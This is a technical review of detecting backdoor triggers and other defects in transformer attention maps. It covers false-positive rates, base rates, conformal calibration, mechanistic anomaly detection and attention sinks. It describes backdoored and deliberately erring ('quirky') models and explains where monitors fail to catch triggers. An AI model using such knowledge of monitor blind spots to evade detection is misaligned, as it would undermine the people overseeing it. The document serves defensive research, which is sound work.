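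Suppose a coding error violates the condition by corrupting 700 of 1,000 maps in the same way, and a detector flags the 100 most unusual. The healthy maps are now the minority, so all 100 flags could fall on them, for a false-positive rate of 33% and a recall of 0. The condition holds for a backdoor whose trigger appears in one input in a thousand, so this warning does not apply there.

Another warning in the survey fits the AtPatch proposal better. Chandola and colleagues say that nearest-neighbour methods fitted to clean data have a high false-positive rate when healthy test cases have too few similar cases in the training data. They add that normal behaviour often changes over time and that it is very difficult to define a region that covers all of it. A developer who collects healthy maps from short film reviews and then runs the model on long ones could face all these problems.

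On healthy data that resemble the reference, an engineer can choose a label-free detector's false-positive rate by moving the cut-off, so neither warning implies that these detectors always raise many false alarms. The claim that they raise many makes more sense for healthy data that differ from the reference, or when the engineer sets the cut-off to catch most defects.

*ADBench* (2022), a later benchmark, compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets of tabular records and found no unsupervised method that was statistically better than the others. With labels for only 1% of the anomalies, most methods that combine a few labels with unlabelled data, which the benchmark calls semi-supervised, outperformed the best unsupervised one. This supports Weng and colleagues' view that giving up labels has a drawback, but the result concerns overall performance and does not give a false-positive rate for a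 detector in use.

In the same benchmark's controlled tests, which used one type of anomaly at a time, the best unsupervised method for each type did better than methods that used labels. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026), which follows the benchmark's procedure, lists the types as global, local, cluster and dependency. In attention, a column far heavier than in any healthy map would be a global anomaly. The map in which each token uses its neighbour would be a dependency anomaly, since it breaks the usual relationship between the features. An engineer who knows what form a defect takes may therefore be able to choose a method that makes up for the missing labels, but has little basis for choosing one to find a defect that nobody has thought of.

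Results from different studies are also hard to combine. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) follows the benchmark's recommendations when comparing its method with 19 others, including isolation forest and the local outlier factor. However, it trains them all on clean data, and the original benchmark did not.

### When a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar data

Researchers call data that differ from the training data "out-of-distribution". Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether an algorithm can learn to flag such data without seeing any during training. Their theory applies to clean-reference detection if the training data are healthy attention maps and the out-of-distribution data are defective ones.

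In their definition, the problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar samples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error that any available rule could achieve. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of distributions under consideration, at a rate that holds for all of them. This is demanding because the algorithm has to handle any defect in the collection without training on any defects.

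They prove that it is impossible when the collection includes every pair of distributions, because healthy and triggered maps can then overlap in feature space. Suppose one region contains 2% of healthy maps and 90% of triggered ones. If 1% of inputs carry the trigger, flagging the region causes false alarms on 1.98% of all inputs and catches triggers in 0.9%, so not flagging is better when both errors count equally. If 10% carry the trigger, the figures are 1.8% and 9%, and flagging is better. A learner trained only on healthy maps cannot determine which case applies.

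Fang and colleagues prove another impossibility result that applies even to distributions that never overlap. It holds when the set of available rules has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), at least one rule accepts infinitely many points as familiar, and every point has a rule that flags it. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, the problem without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find learnable cases, such as images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

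An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which depends on neither a threshold nor the base rate. Learning to rank defective maps above healthy ones can therefore be impossible, even without having to choose a threshold when the base rate is unknown.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory need not be so pessimistic. They let the required sample size depend on the data instead of requiring one size to be enough for every pair of distributions. The problem can still be unlearnable when the distributions do not overlap, but it becomes learnable if every unfamiliar case lies more than some distance τ from the region of familiar ones. They also obtain positive results without this gap, provided that the distributions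 do not overlap and one has a sufficiently smooth density.

Their learner accepts a case only if no unfamiliar distribution compatible with the samples could have produced it. With a gap of τ, it accepts every map within τ of a healthy sample and flags the rest. It never misses a defect. Its only mistakes are false alarms on healthy maps that have no close match in the reference, and these become rarer as the reference grows. Chandola and colleagues warn about this problem in nearest-neighbour methods, and here more healthy data would fix it.

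Garov and Chaudhuri show that a fixed number of samples is enough if the familiar region has a bounded size. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so their features are bounded for inputs of limited length. But the amount of data needed could still be a problem. Dividing each feature's range into ten steps gives 100 cells to cover with two features and 10⁹⁶ with 96. Healthy maps presumably occupy very few of those cells, which would fit Garov and Chaudhuri's suggestion that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst case lacks.

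The gap is a less safe assumption. In the worked example, the triggered map and the harmless one differ by 0.01 in one feature. If the harmless map were in the reference and τ were 0.1, the detector would accept the triggered map. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly reports that, in practice, distance-based methods easily detect data far from the training set but do worse on data close to it.

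### Whether unusual features are the right target

Many detectors take their features or confidence scores from a model that has seen only familiar data. They test whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction, when the intended question is whether it comes from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that because the answers can differ, such methods make errors they cannot eliminate. A larger reference set would not solve this problem.

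For methods that use features, the argument has two premises. First, the features may not distinguish familiar from unfamiliar data, because the model learned them for another purpose. Second, the best way to measure distance depends on the unfamiliar data, which the builder does not have. Usually only a few dimensions are useful, and familiar data alone do not show which ones. In the worked example, the trigger stood out in the direction that the reconstruction detector ignored, but an engineer with only healthy maps could not have known that.

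The paper objects to relying on these methods in general, though it accepts that they sometimes achieve reasonable results on benchmarks. The choice of substitute question also matters. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that confidence-based methods were less effective than feature-based ones, partly because they rest on the false assumption that unfamiliar artefacts in an image always make a model less certain. A backdoored model may be very confident in its wrong answer, so this finding favours examining the model's internal features.

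An engineer debugging a model mainly wants to know whether it is processing an input abnormally, and only secondarily which distribution the input came from. Unusual internal features bear more directly on the first question than the second. But the features may still be uninformative, and the distance may still give weight to the wrong ones.

### Looking for a different reason

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a more ambitious target, mechanistic anomaly detection, which tests whether a model produced an output for the usual reason or a different one. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting what a model represents as true even when its output is unreliable.

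Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the reference data, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a thief replaces it with a good fake, the predicted pictures look the same, but the reason for them has changed. Christiano wants to find inputs that the model handles unusually, whereas an ordinary anomaly detector looks for inputs that are unusual in themselves. He notes that a model may handle a rare input normally or a common one abnormally.

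A detector that could trace an answer to its causes would distinguish the two cases in the worked example, even though their maps are nearly identical. In the harmless case, the first token might receive 0.70 of the weight while the model's answer still depends on the words of the sentence. In the triggered case, the answer depends on the heavily weighted column.

The detector needs an explanation of how the model's parts produce its usual behaviour. Christiano says that ARC does not yet have an adequate definition of such an explanation, and that finding explanations automatically may prove impossible. He proposes a test that assumes both problems are solved. The developer picks a number ε larger than the share of the usual behaviour that could have bad causes. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour is then "plausibly good". The detector treats a new output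 as suspect if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

This test can raise false alarms even on familiar inputs. Suppose ε is 1% and a legitimate reason accounts for 0.5% of the reference behaviour. The other reasons account for 99.5%, which is enough to form a plausibly good set, so the detector flags any output that depends on the rare reason. Christiano considers such errors mild and manageable. Setting ε below 0.5% would avoid this false alarm, but ε must stay above the share of bad causes, and the developer has to estimate that share.

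He regards false alarms on new but legitimate behaviour as more serious. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the reference data, and the model later finds a clever way to stop a thief, the diamond is safe for a reason absent from that data. The detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. Commenting on the post on the Alignment Forum, a reader called Vaniver wrote that in the typical important case, people want a model to do things for unusual reasons. If so, these false alarms would occur when the model was most useful.

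Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, as a partial remedy. When a defence succeeds, the diamond's safety explains both readings, whereas a thief has to deceive the camera and the plate separately. A detector that looked for a shared cause of the two readings could therefore accept the new defence and still flag the tampering, although he says this depends on details that ARC has yet to settle. Where caution is acceptable, he also proposes sending unfamiliar cases for closer oversight, which is less drastic than an automatic patch.

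Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test of the model will reveal. Christiano expects it to be radically easier to recognise an attack once the triggered input has arrived than to find a hidden backdoor in the model. A monitor that reads attention maps while the model runs has the easier task, because it observes the trigger's effect as it happens.

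Existing detectors only approximate the idea. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* hypothesizes that anomalous behaviour produces statistical outliers inside the network, so unusual but harmless features are again a problem. Some of its detectors come closer to measuring reasons. They estimate how much replacing each attention head's output with its average would change the model's final answer. This indicates which heads the answer depends on, whereas an attention map shows only where each head puts its weight.

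Legitimate novelty remains a problem in these experiments. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted a Mahalanobis detector to easy questions without "Bob" and tested whether it could distinguish hard questions with "Bob" from hard questions without it. A hard question that the model answers properly is unfamiliar to the detector but harmless, like the clever defence of the diamond. Mallen and colleagues used AUROC to avoid choosing a threshold, and they acknowledge that finding one that treats such questions as normal may be difficult.

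## Why a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms

AtPatch's detector flagged 8.2% of healthy maps in the CIFAR-10 test, and 92% of its flags were correct. Half the maps in that test were defective, but a deployed model probably receives a far smaller share of defective inputs. As defects become rarer, a larger share of the flags are false.

### Precision and the base rate

Call the base rate π, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* maps, πN are defective, and the detector flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are healthy, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those by mistake. Precision is therefore

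$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

With the CIFAR-10 detector's recall of 1.000 and false-positive rate of 0.082, 100,000 maps would produce these flags:

| Share of maps that are defective | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 4,100 | 92% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 7,380 | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 8,118 | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 8,192 | 1.2% |

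Higher recall cannot improve the last row, because the detector already finds every defect. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.1%, about one eightieth of the measured value, for half of its flags to be correct at that base rate.

Stefan Axelsson's work made this argument well known in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applies Bayes' theorem to an imagined office network that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are real, but if it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless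 records, only about 2% are real.

Recall matters much less in this example. When Axelsson lowers it from 100% to 70% at the stricter false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real falls only from 66% to 58%. He also cites research on industrial plants suggesting that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

Axelsson compared these requirements with published test results. The anomaly detectors raised false alarms at least ten times as often as his example allows, while some detectors of known attacks came close to meeting its requirements. However, he found only one rigorous study of anomaly detectors, and his base rate was an assumption. Detectors of known attacks also had much lower recall when the attacks were new.

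The base rate for a transformer depends on the defect. An attacker may use a backdoor trigger very rarely, so 1 in 1,000 could be too high. Bias can be much more common. In Weng and colleagues' census data, changing a person's age altered the prediction for 19.04% of records. If those records count as defective, the detector's measured error rates give a precision of 85%. In the COMPAS data, changing a person's race altered 8.47% of predictions, and precision would be 48%. A coding error that corrupts every map leaves no healthy maps to flag by mistake, so the relevant base rate is the share of model versions that contain the error.

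At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, almost 99% of the flags from Weng and colleagues' labelled detector would be false, so the rarity of defects is a problem with or without labels. Labels help only if they lower the false-positive rate at the same recall.

### One alarm from many maps

Because a flag in any layer triggers a patch, precision per input is lower still. As an illustration, take a model with 12 layers, each with a false-positive rate of 0.082. If the errors are independent, the share of healthy inputs with at least one false alarm is

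$$1-(1-0.082)^{12}\approx0.64$$

If the false positives always fall on the same inputs, the share of normal inputs flagged stays at 8.2%. It could exceed 64% if they tended to fall on different inputs, up to a limit of 12 × 0.082, or 98%. The real figure is probably between 8.2% and 64%. At 64%, with one defective input in 1,000, precision would be 0.16%.

Examining each head separately would help a detector find a trigger that affects only one or two of them, but it would also create more chances for a false alarm. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 attention maps per input. Even with a false-positive rate of 1% per map, 76% of healthy inputs would cause at least one false alarm if errors were independent.

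An engineer could patch an input only when the detector flags at least three layers. In the 12-layer example with independent errors, this would reduce the share of healthy inputs patched from 64% to about 7%. But the detector would miss any defect that shows up in only one or two layers.

### From AUROC to alarms

Researchers who want to avoid choosing a threshold, as Mallen and colleagues did, report AUROC instead of a false-positive rate. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about the scores. Suppose that healthy and defective scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that the defective average is *d* standard deviations higher. The difference between a random defective score and a random healthy one then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

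$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. An AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to *d* = 1.47. To catch 90% of defects, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations below the defective average. That is only 0.18 above the healthy average, and about 43% of healthy cases score higher.

| AUROC | False-positive rate at 90% recall | Precision at 90% recall, 1 in 1,000 defective | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
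|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 43% | 0.2% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 15% | 0.6% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 83% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 47% | 98% |

If a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 had to catch 90% of such rare defects, 96% of its alarms would still be false.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, and two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently. Suppose a detector scores 70% of defects above every healthy case and scores the other 30% as if they were healthy. Its AUROC is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.85. It can reach 70% recall with no false alarms, but reaching 90% recall would mean flagging 67% of healthy cases.

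AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. The part of the curve where the false-positive rate is below 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to that area. When defects are rare, this is the part that matters, so a study of rare defects should report recall at a very low false-positive rate as well as AUROC.

### Setting a threshold with healthy data

An engineer with no defective examples can't measure recall, but can still limit the false-positive rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that works with any anomaly score. The engineer divides a set of clean inputs into two groups, fits the detector to one group and uses it to score the *n* inputs in the other, called the calibration set. If high scores indicate anomalies, the p-value of a new case is

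$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one}}{n+1}$$

If four of the 999 calibration scores are at least as high as a map's score, the map's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The detector flags a map when its p-value is at most α, so the chance that it flags a healthy map is at most α.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new healthy case is equally likely. If no scores tie, the new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, so it has at most a 1% chance of being in the top 1%. The scores don't have to follow any particular distribution, so a conformal threshold would correct the Gaussian cut-off in the earlier Mahalanobis example, which flagged at least 3% of healthy maps instead of 1%.

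The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. For a particular set, Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the real false-positive rate, which is

$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\;n+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor$$

if the scores are continuous. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, it has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 inputs, a detector with a target of 1% could easily flag more than 1.5% of healthy cases. They also construct stricter p-values that are valid at every threshold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. This costs some recall. With 1,000 calibration cases, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

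### Corrections for many tests

A guarantee for each map is not a guarantee for each input. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To limit false alarms to 1% of healthy inputs across 144 maps, each map needs a threshold of 0.01/144, or about 0.00007. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\leq\frac{0.01}{144}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\geq14{,}399$$

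The engineer therefore needs at least 14,399 clean calibration inputs, compared with 99 for a single map. With exactly 14,399, the detector flags a map only if it scores higher than every calibration map from the same head. The correction works regardless of how the errors in different heads are related.

The detector can instead put the scores from all 144 heads on a common scale and use only the highest as the score for the whole input. The engineer then calibrates one score instead of 144, and 99 inputs are enough for a 1% threshold. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure and not from the detector, so it still holds here. However, a head with erratic scores on healthy inputs can raise the threshold for all the others.

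The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. It sorts *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)}\leq\frac{k}{m}\alpha$$

and flags the *k* smallest. Take ten inputs and a target of 10%. If the four smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.018, 0.033 and 0.038 and the rest are above 0.1, the limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value is above its limit, but the fourth is below, so the procedure flags all four inputs. Bonferroni, with a limit of 0.01 for every input, flags only one.

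Conformal p-values from the same calibration set depend on each other, because unusually low calibration scores make all the new cases look more anomalous. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average if the healthy inputs are independent. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate this on the Shuttle dataset, using an isolation forest and 1,000 calibration cases. With a target false discovery rate of 20%, 18% of the flags were false and the detector found 99% of the anomalies.

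The proof does not cover 144 maps from the same input, because they are not independent. *Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) describes a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli that allows any form of dependence. It divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.55 for 144 maps. If a trigger disturbs 12 heads, this version needs about 6,660 calibration inputs to flag them all at a 1% target, which is fewer than Bonferroni needs. If a trigger disturbs only one head, this version needs more inputs than Bonferroni.

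Benjamini–Hochberg limits the share of false flags directly, but its threshold becomes very strict when defects are rare. If 10 of 10,000 inputs carry a trigger and the target is 10%, flagging ten inputs requires all ten p-values to be at most 0.0001. That takes at least 9,999 calibration inputs and a detector that ranks the triggers above nearly all healthy inputs. A weaker detector may flag nothing. The procedure also needs a batch of inputs, whereas AtPatch has to decide before the model finishes processing each one. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that versions for a continuous stream exist but tend to be more conservative.

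### When the users or the model change

After the model changes, the engineer has to both refit and recalibrate the detector. They can reuse the same clean inputs, but only if there is reason to believe the new model behaves normally on them.

A change in the users is harder to handle. Suppose healthy scores are normally distributed and the threshold flags 1% of them. If a new group of users raises the average score by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%, and a full standard deviation raises it to 9.2%. The engineer could recalibrate on recent inputs, but some of these might contain triggers, whose high scores would raise the threshold and cause misses.

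Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured a similar effect in programs that judge whether a text is harmful. A monitor compared each program's recent scores with a fixed reference. Varied production traffic raised the monitor's false-alarm rate by a factor of 5.4 unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. The monitor examined outputs instead of attention, so the increase may differ in size for attention monitoring.

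One remedy is to give each calibration input a weight *w* for how much more common such inputs are now than when the engineer collected the set. If *s* is the score of the new input, its weighted p-value is

$$p=\frac{w_{\text{new}}+\sum_{i:\,s_i\geq s}w_i}{w_{\text{new}}+\sum_i w_i}$$

Weighting the calibration texts can correct for a change in the mix of inputs if the weights are right and the calibration texts include enough inputs like the new ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration texts are short and 100 are long, and the new users send only long texts. The short texts get a weight of 0 and the long ones a weight of 10. The smallest possible p-value is 10/1,010, or 0.0099, the same as with only 100 calibration texts, so a detector with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00007 could never flag anything.

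Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, call this problem "resolution collapse". Adding randomness to the p-values allows smaller ones, but the detector may then miss a real anomaly because of an unlucky draw. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a smooth curve to the weighted scores. In their experiments, this method made detections where the ordinary weighted method made none, but its guarantee is only approximate, becoming more accurate as the calibration set grows.

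Estimating the weights can also fail. Leong estimated them in a standard way, by training a simple model to tell old inputs from new ones. For three of the four programs, the model separated the two groups perfectly, which pushed every weight to the same minimum allowed value. The correction therefore had no effect, and it produced no warning. Reducing the data to 32 dimensions improved the results for one kind of shift, but Leong did not test it on the others.

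Even correct weights do not fully preserve the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee. Lim constructs a case with 80 calibration points and eight tests in which the false discovery rate is 11.4%, above the target of 10%. The weights in this case are extreme, with the largest 137 times the smallest. Lim also offers a lower threshold that restores the guarantee. Poorly estimated weights seem a greater danger to an engineer than this small excess.

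Other methods look for a lasting change instead of testing each input separately. One of these, the conformal martingale, starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and wealth does not grow on average. An alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off by mistake, however long the monitor runs.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets that multiply wealth by at most 1.5 at each step, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 inputs. Such a monitor could suit a coding error that affects every map, but a single triggered input would not raise an alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that any constant bet loses wealth while nothing has changed, so constant bets are poorly suited to detecting a late change.

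An ordinary martingale also raises an alarm when the change is harmless. In an example from Prinster and colleagues, a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and starts receiving more young patients. The model was trained on many such patients and predicts their risk well, so it needs no retraining. Their method uses weights to adapt to mild changes like this and raises an alarm for severe ones. But its scores depend on the correct answer for each case, such as whether the patient developed sepsis. A developer monitoring attention may lack these answers as well as defect labels.

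*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) presents a method that adjusts its thresholds as data arrive, which reduces false alarms after a shift. But if a faulty update changed every attention map, an adaptive detector's threshold could also adjust to the defect, and the detector could soon treat the faulty maps as normal.

### Recall at a strict threshold

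The conformal guarantee covers only healthy cases. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it, flagging 1% of healthy maps and 1% of defective ones. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds regardless of the score's quality, which instead determines how many anomalies the detector finds.

Tightening the threshold can make a mediocre detector miss most defects. If scores are normally distributed and the AUROC is 0.85, reducing the false-positive rate from 43% to 1% lowers recall from 90% to 19%. At the Bonferroni threshold for 144 maps, the detector would catch about 1% of the defects that affect a single map.

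In the heavy-first-token example, the harmless map had a squared Mahalanobis distance of 17.4 and the triggered one 18.5. If 3% of healthy maps score 17.4 or higher, a threshold that flags only 1% of healthy maps has to be at least 17.4, and it may well be above 18.5. In that case, a detector calibrated to this threshold would no longer flag the harmless map, but it would also miss the triggered one.

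## Studies of healthy models: normal attention that looks abnormal

Healthy transformers produce many attention maps like the harmless one in the invented example, which scored almost as high as a triggered map. Their heads often put most of their weight on a token that carries little meaning, such as a punctuation mark or whatever word comes first. A detector that flags every heavy column would flag nearly every input to such a model.

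### Separator tokens in BERT

BERT has no mask on later tokens, so each token can attend to the whole text. Its input includes a special classification token at the start and a separator token after each passage. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, collected the attention maps of all 144 heads for 1,000 extracts from Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention weight went to the separators. Each extract contained two separators, so an even split across tokens would have given them about 1/64 of the weight.

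Clark and colleagues suggest that a head puts its weight on a separator when its usual function does not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, while words that are not nouns attend mostly to a separator. Another possible explanation is that separators collect a summary of the passage for other heads to use. A separator's own row should then spread its weight over the passage, but Clark and colleagues found that more than 90% of it went to separators.

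Attention concentrated on separators is also common in models that contain a backdoor. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) counted the heads in which a large share of tokens gave their highest weight to the same special token, comma or full stop. On clean inputs, their backdoored models averaged between 47 and 70 such heads out of 96, depending on the dataset. A trigger shifted attention away from the separator in some of these heads, so a detector has to find the attack among many heads that already concentrate on one token.

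Clark and colleagues also found nine heads that put more than half their weight on the token just before or after the one being updated. The Mahalanobis detector in the earlier example flagged a harmless map of this kind.

### Why softmax produces attention sinks

Text-generating models do something similar with the first token. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that Llama-2-7B attended heavily to this token in every layer after the first two, regardless of its meaning. They named such tokens attention sinks and attributed the heavy attention to the softmax.

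The softmax makes every row sum to 1, so a head has to distribute all its weight even when no token is relevant. Spreading the weight evenly would mix irrelevant content into the token being updated. Instead, one token acquires a key during training that matches most queries, which gives it a high score. It also acquires a short value vector, so the weight it receives adds little to the head's output. Adding this output to the existing vector for the token being updated leaves that vector almost unchanged.

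Suppose that three tokens have value vectors of length 0.1, 2 and 2. With equal weights, the output can be as long as (0.1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.37. With weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, it can be no longer than 0.09 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.29. The head contributes very little in the second case, even though its weights look like over-attention to the first token.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key points in a similar direction to the other tokens' queries, which produces high attention scores. It also found that the first token's value vector is much shorter than average.

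The first token suits this role because the mask lets every later token attend to it, and its meaning hardly matters. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens of a long text with line breaks, Llama-2-13B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 5.40 to 5.60, whereas removing those tokens ruined its predictions. Gu and colleagues also moved the sink to the second or third position by training small models with a fixed token always in that position.

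Sinks can also occur after the start of a text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) linked sinks to tokens whose internal vectors contain a few enormous numbers, sometimes 10,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token has these numbers. In LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or line break has them too, and in Mistral-7B so do other punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of". Sun and colleagues found that these tokens contribute nearly the same vector to every update. A sink may therefore change the output while adding very little information about the particular text.

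### How common sinks are

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first column of its attention map averages more than 0.3, and they recommend comparing models on texts of the same length, such as 64 tokens. If each row of a 64-token map spread its weight evenly over the tokens the mask allows, the first column would average 0.07, so the mask alone does not explain these sinks. The table gives the percentage of heads that exceed the 0.3 threshold.

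| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated | Chat version, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 | 92.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 | 98.9 |

A stricter test gives lower but still large figures. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted heads whose average attention to the first token was above 0.8, using 170 prompts on the Llama 3.1 family. The share was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model, or about 12,600 of its 16,128 heads. The trigger columns in the digit model averaged 0.71, so a threshold low enough to catch them would flag thousands of healthy heads in a model like the larger Llama.

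### What sinks are for, and models without them

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much each layer mixes information between tokens. After many layers, or over a long text, this mixing can make the tokens' vectors too alike to carry distinct information. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the other tokens' vectors much more when the researchers left out the beginning-of-sequence token that served as the sink.

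If this theory is right, models trained on longer texts should form more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on the same amount of data but with different text lengths. Models trained on 128-token texts had essentially no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the length increased. The comparison within the Llama family also fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence because the larger models differ from the smaller ones in more than size.

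Barbero and colleagues go further and suggest that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long texts. Newer designs make that doubtful. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate after the attention step, which multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. In the notation of *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), slightly simplified, the new output for token *t* is

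$$\sigma(x_tW)\cdot O_t$$

where *O*ₜ is the head's original output, *x*ₜ is the token's vector, *W* is learned, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A head with nothing to add can now have a gate near 0, so it doesn't need a sink.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that this gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. On a test with texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. When all heads shared one gate score, the first token still received 30.1% of attention. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that the gate also has to depend on the token's current vector, because fixed gates left strong sinks in place. These results suggest that a head needs some way to contribute nothing, and that a sink is just the way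 it learns in ordinary training.

GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, uses another method. It adds a learned term to the softmax's denominator:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}+e^{\text{sink}}}$$

The extra term takes a share of the weight without passing on any content, so the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1. In the "not very good" example, the exponentials for "good" added up to 12.83. An extra term of the same size would halve the weights from 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 to 0.29, 0.11 and 0.11.

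Both designs should reduce false alarms from heavy columns, but they make detection harder in other ways. In an ordinary transformer, a row that doesn't sum to 1 is a symptom of a misplaced mask, but in GPT-OSS it is normal. In a gated model, a column can have a weight of 0.9 while the gate cancels nearly all of its effect, so the attention map alone doesn't show whether the weight matters.

### Background patches in images

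Image transformers can develop similar tokens, and these are harder to distinguish from a trigger. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found patches with unusually long vectors (a high "norm"), mainly in uninformative areas of the background. They concluded that the models reuse these patches for internal computations. Sun and colleagues found the same kind of enormous values in the image models CLIP and DINOv2, but not in MAE.

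Language models normally have a sink at the first token, so a detector can allow for it. In CLIP and DINOv2, the patches that act as sinks vary from image to image, so their average position is of little use. Like these harmless patches, a trigger can be a small patch in the background that attracts a lot of attention. A detector could record the normal number of heavy columns instead of their positions, but it would then miss a trigger that took the place of a harmless patch, because the count would stay the same.

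Darcet and colleagues add registers, extra tokens that are not part of the image, to take over the role of these patches. In a large version of DINOv2 with registers, Sun and colleagues found that most of the classification token's attention in the last layer went to one particular register. The detector can therefore treat heavy attention to that fixed position as normal. Adding registers normally requires training a new model, although *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes the long vectors from existing models by editing the neurons that create them.

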